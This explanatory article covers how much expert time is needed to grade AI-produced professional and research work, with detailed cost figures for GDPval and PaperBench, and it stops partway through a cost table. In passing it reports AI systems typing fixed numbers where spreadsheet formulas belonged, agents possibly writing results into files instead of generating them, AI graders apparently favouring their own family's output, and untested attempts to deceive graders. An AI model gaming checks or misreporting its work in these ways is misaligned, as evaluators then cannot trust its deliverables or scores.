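# Expert grading effort for AI-produced professional and research deliverables

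## What it means to grade a piece of work, and how the effort is counted

In expert grading, someone who knows the field judges a finished piece of professional or research work. This has become a sizeable cost in evaluating artificial intelligence (AI). AI systems now produce market reports, financial models, product designs and replications of research papers, and the organisations that test these systems often ask people experienced in such work to judge the results. The tests usually take the form of a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that several AI systems attempt. The deliverable is what a system hands in, such as a spreadsheet, a report, a design file or a code repository.

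The grading hours available to a project determine how many deliverables it can judge and how carefully. Projects count those hours differently, so a figure in minutes from one paper may measure something quite different from a figure in hours from another.

### From looking up an answer to opening a file

A multiple-choice answer takes almost no effort to grade because the question writer has already decided which option is correct. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) formally defines grading as deciding whether a response belongs to the question's set of correct answers. For most questions, that set is too large to list because people can phrase a correct answer in many ways. Multiple choice reduces the set to one option, so a program can grade a response by comparing the model's letter with the one in the key.

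Even grading by looking up the correct answer can go wrong. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests, describes models that chose the right option but lost the mark because they did not follow the required format. The remedy was a matching function that accepts the letter, the exact text of the option or both, and ignores capitals, punctuation and spacing, so no doctor has to read the answers.

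The more serious problem is that a multiple-choice test measures whether a model can tell the right option from wrong ones, which is easier than producing the answer. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model on the answer options without the questions, and it still picked correctly 83 percent of the time on a test with two options per question.

Longer answers need more judgment to grade. *JFinBench* (2026), which draws on Japanese financial certification exams, uses a different method for each of four answer types. A program extracts the letter from a multiple-choice answer. An AI grader marks short answers and accepts equivalent wordings. Forms earn credit for each blank that matches the key, and essays earn the fraction of the key points that they cover. An AI grader is a language model or agent that judges deliverables; papers also call it an automated grader, autograder or LLM judge.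 Some AI graders only read what they receive, while others open files, run code or search for facts before they decide.

All of these steps still rely on an answer key, which helps a great deal. On a set of mathematics problems, Chandak and colleagues gave a very small model the correct answer and asked it only whether a response matched. Its agreement with the true grades was 0.97, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A model several hundred times larger scored 0.72 without the correct answer.

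A slide deck has no key of this kind, because two consultants with the same brief will hand in different decks and a client might accept either. The grader has to judge quality directly, and reading the deliverable may not reveal what determines its quality. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes two sorts of missing evidence. Some is in the state of files, databases or running programs, and some is in the outside world, as when a report recommends a drug dose and the grader must check current prescribing information. The survey is about AI graders, but a human expert given the same file has the same problem.

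Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues (2026) found in *FrontierFinance*, a benchmark of financial modelling tasks, that AI systems often typed fixed numbers into spreadsheets where formulas belonged. These spreadsheets look complete, and only a grader who clicks into the cells will discover that the results don't update when an assumption is changed.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's test of whether AI agents can replicate machine-learning papers. Starace and colleagues consider it infeasible in practice to establish that code is correct without running it, so they copy each submission to a fresh machine and run it before grading starts. This also helps to separate results that the code generates from results that the agent wrote into the files beforehand.

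### How graders reach a verdict

In a **pairwise comparison**, a grader judges which of two deliverables for the same task is better, or whether they tie. One of the two is often a reference deliverable, a professional's own finished version of the task. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of tasks from dozens of occupations, used this method. Experts from the relevant occupation received the request and any accompanying files, and ranked a set of unlabelled deliverables. Removing the labels only partly guards against bias for or against machines, because the models had recognisable styles and one of them, Grok, occasionally referred to itself by name. A project that uses comparison does not have to define quality in advance, but the result is relative, so beating a weak reference proves less than beating a strong one.

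**Rubric scoring** uses a written list of criteria, often weighted. PaperBench arranges its criteria in a tree. A submission passes or fails each criterion at the lowest level, and each level above takes the weighted average of the scores directly below it, ending in one overall score at the top. For example, a branch with a passed criterion of weight 2 and a failed criterion of weight 1 scores two thirds.

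Other projects combine their criteria differently. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of banking, consulting and legal tasks, counts a task as complete only if every criterion passes, so the submission that scored two thirds above would score zero. Krumdick and colleagues use graduated levels and deduct more for mistakes that would take a person a long time to fix.

**Holistic judgment** is one overall verdict, without scores for separate criteria. For *Remote Labor Index*, a benchmark of freelance projects, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) asked graders whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's deliverable as the commissioned work. This also involved a comparison, because the graders used the freelancer's version as the standard for accepting or rejecting the AI's.

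Researchers disagree about whether rubrics improve grading. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed rubrics first and dropped them because a deliverable could satisfy the listed elements and still fall below professional standards, particularly in design. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) argues the opposite for long research reports and coding work, where a single holistic score easily hides critical errors. Both are probably right about the work they consider, since a logo can fail in a way that nobody thought to list, but a checklist can direct the grader to the one wrong cell in a financial model.

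The choice between rubric and holistic grading also affects how many hours the work takes. A grader using a rubric with hundreds of criteria has to make hundreds of checks, and someone has to write the rubric first. A holistic grader doesn't need a rubric and can stop once the answer is clear.

Two experts may grade the same deliverable differently, whatever the method. Inter-grader agreement is how often they reach the same verdict. Projects commonly collect and pay for two or three verdicts on each deliverable so that one person's opinion doesn't settle the result.

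### Preparation, single judgments and the total

Reports of "grading effort" mix up three quantities.

Preparation time is the expert time that goes into rubrics, tests and reference deliverables before any grading begins. It can be large even when no human does the grading. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark of web-search tasks, took at least 1,000 hours of human labour to build 130 tasks and the automated judges that score them. That works out to nearly eight hours a task, a figure calculated from the published numbers rather than reported by the project. It includes the time spent collecting the tasks as well as preparing to grade them.

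Grading time is what one grader spends on one judgment. Total grading hours are what the whole exercise consumes:

**total grading hours = tasks × attempts × graders × grading time**

Here "attempts" means the number of deliverables submitted for one task, across all AI systems and repeated runs, and "graders" means the number of people who judge each deliverable. Where graders compare AI deliverables with one another, the number of comparisons replaces the number of attempts.

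The number of grades grows quickly. Patwardhan and colleagues sampled each model three times per task and had three graders judge each sample, for nine judgments per task for each model. In APEX-Agents, eight agents attempted 480 tasks eight times each, and with about four criteria per task, an AI grader issued some 125,000 separate grades. At a hypothetical and rather generous pace of one minute per grade, human experts would have needed more than 2,000 hours.

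A figure "per task" or "per project" is therefore ambiguous unless the paper states how many deliverables and graders it covers. Mazeika and colleagues report the time for a single evaluation and note that the total per project is higher because each verdict is based on two or three evaluations.

To say whether grading is expensive, one needs something to compare it with. The natural yardstick is production time, the hours a professional needs to make the deliverable. Dividing one by the other gives the grading-to-production ratio:

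**grading-to-production ratio = grading time ÷ production time**, for the same task

Suppose a consultant needs 20 hours to write a market report, and an expert needs 2 hours to judge one. The ratio is 0.1, which sounds cheap. Now let four AI systems attempt the report once each, with three graders per deliverable. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

| Item | Calculation | Hours | Cost at $100 an hour |
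|---|---|---|---|
| Producing the report once | – | 20 | $2,000 |
| One judgment | – | 2 | $200 |
| All grading | 1 task × 4 attempts × 3 graders × 2 hours | 24 | $2,400 |
| All grading, plus a rubric that took 10 hours to write | 24 + 10 | 34 | $3,400 |

At equal hourly pay, grading costs more than producing the work once when the number of judgments (attempts multiplied by graders per attempt) exceeds the production time divided by the time per judgment. If judging a report takes a tenth of the time needed to write one, grading costs more than writing a report with more than ten judgments. GDPval has nine judgments per task, so grading one model's work costs more than doing the task once if each judgment takes more than a ninth of the time needed to do the task.

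The rubric in the example takes 10 hours to prepare, however many systems are tested. Each added system requires another six hours of grading, so the rubric's share of the total hours shrinks with each one.

### Where the times come from

A ratio is only as good as the two times in it, and these often come from different kinds of record.

Software logs are the measure of grading time that relies least on memory. Patwardhan and colleagues took grading time from task-monitoring software and counted only the first time each expert graded a given task. Experts review faster as they become familiar with a task, so multiplying this first-time figure by the number of judgments will probably overstate the total hours.

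Logs can also supply production time. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark in which web agents build documents and spreadsheets, reconstructs the hours from the edit history of files in Google Drive, at intervals of about three minutes. An edit history doesn't capture reading that someone does before the first edit or after the last one.

Timesheets depend on the worker's own entries and on what the project counts as work. In PaperBench, the people who replicated papers logged their active hours, and Starace and colleagues added any time when a participant's machine ran experiments unattended, such as overnight. The resulting total is longer than the time participants spent actively working, so comparing it with hours of attentive grading understates the relative effort of grading.

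The freelancers in the Remote Labor Index self-reported how long they had spent on projects they had already completed. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) warn that such figures may be biased, but are somewhat reassured by how well the hours correlate with the freelancers' pay. This check is useful but limited, because a freelancer who charges by the hour could inflate both.

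GDPval's production times are also self-reports, which other professionals in the occupation reviewed and corrected. Brand and Burnham describe them more loosely, as times obtained by having experts complete the tasks, and a reader could easily think the experts were timed.

Estimates are the weakest evidence, and they can be too low or too high. For FrontierFinance, a finance professional estimated that the average task would take 12.5 hours, but the analysts who did the work took 18.3. Krumdick and colleagues explain that the estimate assumed an efficient expert in a familiar workflow, whereas the analysts had to follow someone else's rubric. In APEX-Agents, experts estimated 1.70 hours for a sample of tasks that took 1.37, so there is no standard correction for estimates. Using estimated instead of measured time can considerably change the ratio of grading time to task time. In FrontierFinance,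 a hypothetical two hours of grading would be 16 percent of the estimated time but 11 percent of the measured time.

Some datasets mix recorded and estimated times. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation organisation METR, uses recorded human attempts for 148 of its 169 tasks and researchers' estimates for the other 21. Grading time can also be an estimate. For example, PaperBench's cost comparison between human and AI graders uses an assumed number of hours per paper.

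Instructions to graders also affect the average grading time. Mazeika and colleagues asked graders to keep within a time limit, which a few exceeded. A limit lowers the average by shortening the longest judgments, so the average partly reflects how much time the project was willing to pay for. Mazeika and colleagues also told graders to stop and fail a deliverable if they found a flaw that made it unusable. FrontierFinance similarly puts a pass-or-fail gate at the top of its rubric. If a model draws on the wrong fiscal period, for example, it scores zero and graders can skip the remaining criteria.

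Stopping at a fatal flaw is sensible, since further reading would not change the verdict, but grading time then depends on the quality of the work. Suppose a grader needs 5 minutes to spot a fatal flaw and 60 minutes to review a sound deliverable in full. If nine in ten deliverables have a fatal flaw, the average judgment takes 10.5 minutes. If only three in ten do, the average is 43.5 minutes, even though the grader works just as carefully. Mazeika and colleagues report that the AI deliverables they tested often had glaring errors, and they predict that evaluation will take longer as the work improves.

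## GDPval: experts comparing office deliverables

GDPval has unusually good figures on grading time because Patwardhan and colleagues also wanted to know whether a professional saves time by letting a model attempt a task first. That depends on how long the professional spends checking the model's output.

### What the experts compared

Patwardhan and colleagues chose GDPval's occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP). Within each sector, they picked the mostly computer-based occupations with the highest total wages. This gave them 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, film editors and private detectives. The full benchmark has 30 tasks per occupation, or 1,320 in total. OpenAI released five per occupation, and the grading figures below cover only these 220 tasks.

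In one task, which Patwardhan and colleagues show on a conference poster, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to turn a file of notes and a file of screenshots into a manual on handling reservations. The manual must be a PDF that looks professional on screen and in print. To judge two such manuals properly, a grader has to read the notes, follow the steps in each manual, check that the screenshots are beside the right steps, and look at the layout.

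The task writers averaged 14 years of experience, and OpenAI accepted fewer than one applicant in ten. Each task then went through about five human reviews, or about 6,600 for the full set (calculated). Patwardhan and colleagues don't report how long these reviews took, so GDPval's preparation time is unknown, though it must be large.

For the blind rankings, OpenAI recruited more experts from the same occupations, who wrote a detailed justification for each ranking. These justifications show that the experts gave a lot of weight to appearance. GPT-5 followed instructions and calculated well but lost mainly because of formatting, and more than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues then gave it a longer prompt with instructions to convert its files to images and inspect them. The squares disappeared and its win rate rose by five percentage points.

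Brand and Burnham worry that little is known about what OpenAI did to get experts to judge as a paying customer would, instead of reacting to surface features. The worry is fair, but formatting isn't always superficial. For example, a golf club could not print a manual with black squares in it.

### What one review costs

A grader's first review of a task took 109 minutes on average, according to the monitoring software. At the median wage for the occupation, that time is worth $86. A professional needed 404 minutes, worth $361, to make the deliverable. Grading therefore took about 27 percent as long as making the deliverable and cost about 24 percent as much.

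The dollar figures are based on median wages rather than the experts' actual pay. Patwardhan and colleagues describe their experts as well compensated but don't publish the rates, and they note that median wages probably understate the cost of such experienced people. This affects the totals more than the ratio between production and review costs, since both are calculated from the same wages.

Elsewhere in the paper, a table of task characteristics gives a mean production time of 9.49 hours for the same 220 tasks, well above the 6.7 hours that 404 minutes amounts to. Patwardhan and colleagues do not explain the gap. One possibility is that the table averages the estimates of several experts per task, while the 404 minutes come from the task writers' own reports after correction. The choice matters for the ratio in time but hardly for the ratio in money:

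| Source of the production figure | Production | Review | Ratio (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time, analysis of savings | 404 minutes | 109 minutes | 27% |
| Time, table of tasks | 569 minutes | 109 minutes | 19% |
| Cost, analysis of savings | $361 | $86 | 24% |
| Cost, table of tasks | $398 | $86 | 22% |

"About a fifth to a quarter" is a fair reading of all four rows.

That fraction is a poor guide to any single task because production times vary so much. Half of the tasks take five hours or less, a quarter take under two and a half, and the longest takes 100. An average-length review would take more than three times as long as a half-hour task but less than 2 percent as long as the 100-hour task.

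Patwardhan and colleagues don't break review time down by task length, but their averages suggest that it is not proportional to production time. The averages work out to about $54 per hour of production and $47 per hour of review, although both use the same wage for each occupation. This difference can only arise if review time is a smaller fraction of production time in the better-paid occupations.

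### When checking the model's work pays

Patwardhan and colleagues put the review time into a simple model of office life. A professional gives the task to an AI system, waits, reviews the result, and either accepts it or does the whole task by hand. They call this "try 1 time, then fix it":

**expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H**

M is the time the model takes, R is the review time, and H is the time the professional needs to do the task unaided. The win rate, w, is how often graders rated the model's deliverable better than the human one, and it serves as a proxy for the chance that the professional accepts the result.

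GPT-5 was 90 times faster than the professionals, which puts M at about 4.5 minutes, and its win rate was 39 percent. The expected time is then 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, against 404 without the model, a speed-up of 1.12 times. GPT-4o took little more than a minute but won only 12.5 percent of its comparisons. Its expected time is about 464 minutes, so a professional who tried it first would lose an hour per task on average.

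Somewhere between these two win rates lies the point where reviewing the model's work starts to pay. Trying the model saves time if M + R + (1 − w) × H is less than H. Subtracting H from both sides and rearranging gives:

**w > (M + R) ÷ H**

For GPT-5, the threshold is 113.5 ÷ 404, or about 28 percent. Because M is so small, the threshold is close to the ratio of grading time to production time. If grading takes 27 percent as long as production, a model has to succeed slightly more than 27 percent of the time to be worth trying. With the production time of 9.49 hours, the threshold falls to 20 percent, which is still above GPT-4o's success rate.

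The next table compares each of the four models that Patwardhan and colleagues analysed with its threshold. The speed-ups come from their paper, and the model times and thresholds are calculated from its numbers.

| Model | Model time (minutes) | Win rate | Win rate needed | Speed-up, one try | Speed-up, repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.2 | 12.5% | 27.3% | 0.87x | 0.46x |
| o4-mini | 2.2 | 29.1% | 27.5% | 1.02x | 1.06x |
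| o3 | 2.5 | 35.2% | 27.6% | 1.08x | 1.28x |
| GPT-5 | 4.5 | 39.0% | 28.1% | 1.12x | 1.39x |

In the last column, the professional keeps asking for a new version until one is good enough. The expected time becomes (M + R) ÷ w, since a model that succeeds 39 percent of the time needs about 2.6 tries on average, each with its own review. The threshold doesn't change. Above it, retrying saves more time than a single try, but below it, retrying can take far longer than doing the task by hand. With GPT-4o, the professional would spend nearly 15 hours on a task that takes less than seven by hand. Patwardhan and colleagues think this calculation overstates the time needed, because a real user would improve the prompt after each failure and get quicker at reviewing.

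Review time also limits the savings. Even if a model won every comparison and delivered its work instantly, the professional would still spend 109 minutes reviewing each task, so the speed-up could not exceed about 3.7 times. The raw speed advantage of 90 times applies only if nobody reviews the work.

How far should one trust the figure of 1.12? It has errors in both directions, and some of them are large.

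The harshest assumption is that the professional redoes every losing deliverable from scratch. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review cases where GPT-5 had lost. About 29 percent of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and in 23 percent the new expert thought the model's version was better. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", meaning that someone could have used the work. If a professional redid only the bad and catastrophic cases, the speed-up would be about 2.2 times instead of 1.12.

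The published figure is also too favourable because the speed-ups follow from multiplying the average failure rate by the average production time, even though win rates were highest on tasks of up to two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. Suppose one task takes 1 hour and has a win rate of 60 percent, and another takes 12 hours and has a win rate of 20 percent. Multiplying the average time of 6.5 hours by the average failure rate of 60 percent gives 3.9 hours of redoing per task. The true average is 5 hours, because the longer task fails more often.

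Patwardhan and colleagues list several other weaknesses, including that the production times are self-reported. The formula leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which in some fields would outweigh any saving, and the possibility that the human version is poor. It also counts no review time for human work, although a professional would normally reread a report or have a supervisor check it. If reviewing the professional's version also took 109 minutes, the threshold for GPT-5 would drop from 28 to 22 percent, and its speed-up would rise to 1.20.

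The 109-minute review time is probably too long for an ordinary office check, but it is a much better measure of the expert time needed to grade a benchmark. The graders were new to each task and had to study the request and its files before they could judge anything. They also had to rank at least two deliverables and write a justification. A manager who set the task already knows what it involves and has one document to read.

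### The bill for testing one model

Nine judgments for each of the 220 tasks come to 1,980 comparisons for one model. The following totals are calculated from the published averages.

| Work | Calculation | Hours | Cost at median wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading one model | 1,980 × 109 minutes, or × $86 | about 3,600 | about $170,000 |
| Producing all 220 deliverables once | 220 × 404 minutes, or × $361 | about 1,480 | about $79,000 |

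Grading one model's work would thus take more than twice as long as having professionals do all the tasks. Grading would still take more time even using the longer production time of 9.49 hours, which raises the second row to about 2,090 hours.

The 3,600 hours are an upper estimate, since the 109 minutes are a first-time figure and experts get faster with repetition. An expert could also rank several deliverables in one sitting and so read the files once for more than one comparison. Patwardhan and colleagues don't report how many deliverables a grader usually ranked at once, but they state that a comparison took over an hour on average. If that average counts each of the 1,980 comparisons separately, the total is at least 1,980 hours, again more than the production time.

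At the upper estimate, grading all seven models in the paper would take about 25,000 hours, or 12 years of full-time work for one person, and cost about $1.2 million. Ranking the models side by side would take considerably less work, so the true figure could be several times smaller. Even so, the scale explains why Patwardhan and colleagues list cost among their benchmark's limitations and why they looked for a cheaper alternative.

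### The AI grader

OpenAI's cheaper alternative is an AI grader that compares two deliverables as the experts do. Patwardhan and colleagues trained it on top of GPT-5 and offer it as a free public service. Without it, an outside researcher who downloaded the 220 tasks would have to find graders in 44 occupations. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend comparison by human experts and do not consider the AI grader a full substitute.

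To measure how well it does, they turn each verdict into a number: 1 if the grader prefers the model's deliverable, 0 if the grader prefers the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two verdicts on the same deliverable is:

**agreement = 1 − |first score − second score|**

GDPval scores agreement between two graders as 1 if they choose the same winner, 0 if they choose opposite winners, and 0.5 if only one calls a tie. Averaged over the samples, agreement was 65.7 percent between the AI grader and human experts, and 70.8 percent among human experts.

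The five-point gap is larger than it looks, because a grader that answered "tie" every time would score at least 50 percent. It would get half credit whenever the expert named a winner and full credit whenever the expert called a tie. Measured from that floor, the AI grader reaches about three quarters of the human level (15.7 points against 20.8).

The formula also gives higher agreement when cases are easy. If a model is so weak that experts reject its work 85 percent of the time, a grader who always prefers the human version will agree with them on at least 85 percent of deliverables without reading any. Patwardhan and colleagues found the highest agreement, for both human and AI graders, on the less capable models. They did not use the usual statistics that correct for chance agreement, such as Cohen's kappa, because their scores are ordered values rather than plain categories. But versions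 of those statistics exist for ordered values and would have been more informative here.

The human figure matters as much as the AI figure. Experts with years of experience in the same occupation give quite different verdicts on the same task, even though they often spend well over an hour on it, so the estimate of grading effort has to include a factor of three for graders.

Patwardhan and colleagues marked 12 of the 220 tasks as ungradable because the AI grader failed on them too often, and left them out of the agreement figures. The grader has no internet access, so it can't judge a task that involves finding music online. It can run only Python, which rules out three software tasks in other languages. It has trouble with sounds other than speech, and missing fonts can make a human's document look worse than it did on the author's computer. A better-equipped grader would avoid most of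 these problems.

The AI grader also agreed less with experts on the work of OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that language models favour their own output. An outside test gave results consistent with such a bias. Inspect Evals, an open-source collection of AI tests, includes a version of GDPval, which its developers used to run GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting. OpenAI's grader, which judges every submission three times, gave the model an average score of 47.3 percent, plus or minus 6.2 points. On OpenAI's official leaderboard, the same model at the same setting won or tied only 34.6 percent of the time.

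The gap is twice the stated margin and is in the direction expected if GPT-5 graded its own output leniently. One run cannot prove favouritism, though, because the outsiders' model also used somewhat different tools.

### Who grades GDPval now

OpenAI has continued to report GDPval scores for its new models but has given less and less information about the grading. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* reported a 70.9 percent rate of wins and ties for that model, as judged by human experts. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* reported 83.0 percent. A month later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported 84.9 percent for the new model, 80.3 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The GPT‑5.5 announcement does not state who or what did the grading.

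Human experts probably still grade the models on OpenAI's leaderboard. Epoch AI, which republishes the leaderboard's scores, describes the method as a blind comparison by a domain expert, and Patwardhan and colleagues still call the AI grader experimental on their 2026 poster. But Brand and Burnham noted in February 2026 that OpenAI had not stated how many judges it used in evaluations after the original paper. If OpenAI kept to nine judgments per task, grading GPT-5.5 and its Pro version alone would have taken up to 7,200 hours of expert time, and using fewer graders would be an obvious way to save money.

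OpenAI should name the graders each time it publishes a score, because a change of grader could look much like the gain from a new generation of model. In the Inspect Evals run, the AI grader gave a score about 13 points higher than the official one. By comparison, GPT-5.4 led GPT-5.2 by 12 points.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs its own version, GDPval-AA, on the 220 released tasks without human graders. When Brand and Burnham reviewed it, a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, judged every comparison. It switched to a panel of three AI judges on 15 June 2026, according to the *GDPval-AA v2* entry on the reference site systems-analysis.ru.

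Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the current version, 2.1, in which each model attempts every task once. Software then pairs two models' submissions for the same task, labels them A and B at random and passes them to one of three judges: GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5. Each comparison therefore gets one verdict. Using different judges across many comparisons limits the effect of any one judge's bias toward models from its own family, but unlike GDPval's three experts, it doesn't provide a second opinion on a particular deliverable.

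The judges see the request, the reference files and both submissions as extracted text and page images. Comparisons that involve audio or video go to Gemini 3.8 Flash, which can process those formats directly. Early comparisons spread each model evenly over tasks, judges and opponents. Later ones more often pair models with similar ratings, because a comparison provides more information when its outcome is hard to predict. A human grading project could save effort by choosing pairs the same way.

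Artificial Analysis calculates Elo ratings from the verdicts, using a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. The calculation also accounts for each judge's reliability, which the firm estimates from past verdicts. The firm fixes the scale by setting one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* page listed Claude Opus 5.5 first at 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856. Each rating has a margin of about 26 points, so the order of these three is uncertain. On the usual Elo scale, Claude Opus 5.5's 266-point lead over the DeepSeek model means it would win about 82 percent of direct comparisons between the two.

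These comparisons don't include the professionals' own deliverables. Without using any expert hours, the ratings can show that an AI judge prefers one model's slide decks to another's, but not how often either model's deck would beat the one that a professional spent a day making.

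## PaperBench: grading attempts to replicate machine-learning papers

GDPval's experts took under two hours on average to judge an office deliverable. Checking a replicated research paper takes far longer, and OpenAI used an AI system for PaperBench's routine grading from the start. Starace and colleagues published the benchmark in April 2025, so its scores and prices are out of date, but later projects still use its method and compare their own AI graders with it.

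### The task and the rubric

The agent receives a machine-learning paper with clarifications from the paper's authors. It must write all the code for the experiments and a script that runs them. It may browse the internet but may not look at the authors' code, and it never sees the rubric. The 20 papers were all talks or spotlights at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning.

The script may run for up to 12 hours before grading. The agents' scripts took 5.5 minutes on average, which suggests most attempted only a small part of the experiments.

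The rubrics contain 8,316 pass-or-fail criteria of three types. For a code criterion, the grader checks whether the source code correctly implements part of the method. For an execution criterion, the grader checks whether the script ran a particular experiment, and for a result criterion, whether the output agrees with a finding in the paper. Result criteria alone would be enough to define a replication, but Starace and colleagues added the other two types to give agents credit for partial progress. Their counts for each paper add up to 3,674 code criteria (44 percent), 4,076 execution criteria (49 percent) and 566 result criteria (7 percent).

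An invented rubric with three criteria illustrates how the scores combine. The first branch, "the new training method works", has weight 2 and contains a code criterion of weight 3 and an execution criterion of weight 1. The other branch, "the new method beats the old one", has weight 1 and contains a single result criterion. An agent writes correct code, but the training run crashes and produces no result.

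- First branch: (3 × 1 + 1 × 0) ÷ 4 = 0.75
- Other branch: 0
- Whole submission: (2 × 0.75 + 1 × 0) ÷ 3 = 0.5

The submission scores 50 percent although it met only one criterion in three.

The weights express how important a criterion is, not how long it takes to check. One paper, about training neural networks to solve physics equations, has 1,963 criteria. A human grader would have to check each one, even though the average criterion is worth about 0.05 percent of that paper's score.

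### How long an expert needs

In preliminary experiments, Starace and colleagues found that expert grading took "on the order of tens of hours" per paper, but in a chart comparing human and AI graders, they assumed 12 hours at a hypothetical $100 an hour, or $1,200 per attempt. They also split the rubric's criteria until they estimated that an expert who knew the paper could check each one in less than 15 minutes.

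With an average of 416 criteria per paper, these figures are easy to compare. The minutes per criterion and the 104 hours are calculated.

| Hours per attempt | Minutes per criterion | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.7 | Cost chart |
| 20 | 2.9 | Low end of "tens of hours" |
| 40 | 5.8 | Also "tens of hours" |
| 104 | 15 | Design ceiling for every criterion |

Twelve hours looks too short, because a grader would have only 1.7 minutes for each rubric item to find the relevant code, understand it and decide whether it is correct.

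It is less implausible than it looks, though, because a few huge rubrics raise the average number of criteria. The median paper has 192, which leaves nearly four minutes for each. Criteria also fail in groups. A submission without a script automatically fails every execution and result criterion, which together make up 56 percent of the total, and a grader who finds an early crash in the log can probably mark dozens of criteria as failed at once.

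The estimate of "tens of hours" is still the better evidence because it comes from people who did the grading. If grading takes 30 hours, an expert would cost $3,000 per attempt instead of $1,200.

Writing the rubrics took even longer in calendar time, at several weeks per paper. Two research engineers drafted each one, colleagues reviewed it, and one of the paper's authors then checked it, often over several rounds. This took "many tens of hours" of labour per paper, including the clarifications. OpenAI approached 42 authors to find 20 who would help. Grading by hand also takes tens of hours, so writing a rubric takes very roughly as much labour as grading with it once or twice.

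### Grading time against replication time

Starace and colleagues estimate that an expert needs at least several days to replicate one of these papers. To get a human score, they hired eight people who had a PhD in machine learning or were working on one, and collected three attempts at each of four papers. After a week, only the best attempt at each paper continued. Participants could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT.

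On the three papers where someone reached 48 hours, the best human attempts averaged 41.4 percent. OpenAI's o1 model scored 26.6 percent on the same papers. It led early on, but its scores mostly levelled off after the first hour, and the humans overtook it after about a day.

Dividing the 12 hours of grading by these 48 hours gives 25 percent, close to GDPval's ratio. The match is probably a coincidence, because the 12 hours are an assumption and the 48 hours include time when experiments ran unattended. The work was also far from finished, as the best human attempts scored 72.4 percent on code criteria but only 20.4 percent on execution and 8.9 percent on results.

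If the rest of the work went at the same pace, a full replication would take about 116 hours, and 12 hours of grading would be about 10 percent of that. If grading takes 30 hours, it is over 60 percent of the 48 hours. The evidence can't narrow the range much further.

### How the AI grader works

OpenAI's AI grader, SimpleJudge, handles each criterion separately:

1. Software selects the kinds of file that matter for the criterion. For code and execution criteria, it keeps source code, documentation and settings. For result criteria, it keeps documentation and any data files that the script created or changed.
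2. If these files are too long for the model to read at once, the model sees their names and ranks them by relevance. Only the top ten go to the next step, or fewer if they don't fit.
3. The model receives the paper, the clarifications, the selected files, some preceding criteria for context and the one criterion to grade. It describes what a correct solution would look like, compares this with the files, and gives a 1 or a 0.
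4. Another model, GPT-4o, extracts the score from this answer.

SimpleJudge can't open another file after the ranking, so it will miss a bug in a file that it ranked too low. It can't run code either, so it sees only the output the script produced when OpenAI ran it before grading.

The model also receives the whole paper again with every criterion, whereas a human expert reads it once and remembers it. Grading one attempt uses about 50 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of input, or about 120,000 per criterion (calculated).

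### Testing it against human grades

Starace and colleagues built JudgeEval to test the accuracy of SimpleJudge, the AI grader. It consists of partial replications of five papers, four from PaperBench and one from its development set. Some replications started from scratch and others from the authors' own code. People graded every criterion by hand, and SimpleJudge then had to reproduce their verdicts.

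The main measure is F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of items the AI grader passed that the human also passed. Recall is the share of items the human passed that the AI grader also passed.

**F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)**

Suppose the human and the AI grader each pass 100 criteria, and 83 of them are the same. Precision, recall and F1 are then all 0.83. The AI grader has passed 17 criteria that it should have failed and failed 17 that it should have passed. In JudgeEval, each figure is an average over the papers, and random guessing scores 0.49.

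| Model in SimpleJudge | F1, all criteria | Code | Execution | Results | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.78 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 | $120 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.88 | $830 |

OpenAI chose o3-mini, since o1 cost more than 12 times as much for a gain of 0.01.

The differences between types of criterion make sense, because a grader can check a result by comparing an output with a finding in the paper. Judging whether a program is correct by reading its code is much harder, and 0.72 is not a high score when guessing gets 0.45.

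The test's main weakness is that it treats the human grades as perfect. The cost chart gives the expert an F1 of 1.0, which nobody achieves in practice. GDPval's experts agreed with one another only 71 percent of the time. Narrow pass-or-fail criteria should produce more agreement than that, but if two experts would score, say, 0.90 against each other, SimpleJudge is much closer to human accuracy than it appears on the chart. A second set of human grades on even one of the five papers would have helped show how closely experts agree.

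JudgeEval also doesn't test whether an agent could deceive the grader on purpose. Starace and colleagues recommend such stress tests as future work.

### What the grading costs

PaperBench's published results rest on 646 runs. The totals below are calculated from the costs per attempt.

| Grader | Per attempt | 646 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, 30 hours (hypothetical) | $3,000 | $1.9 million |
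| Expert, 12 hours | $1,200 | $775,000 |
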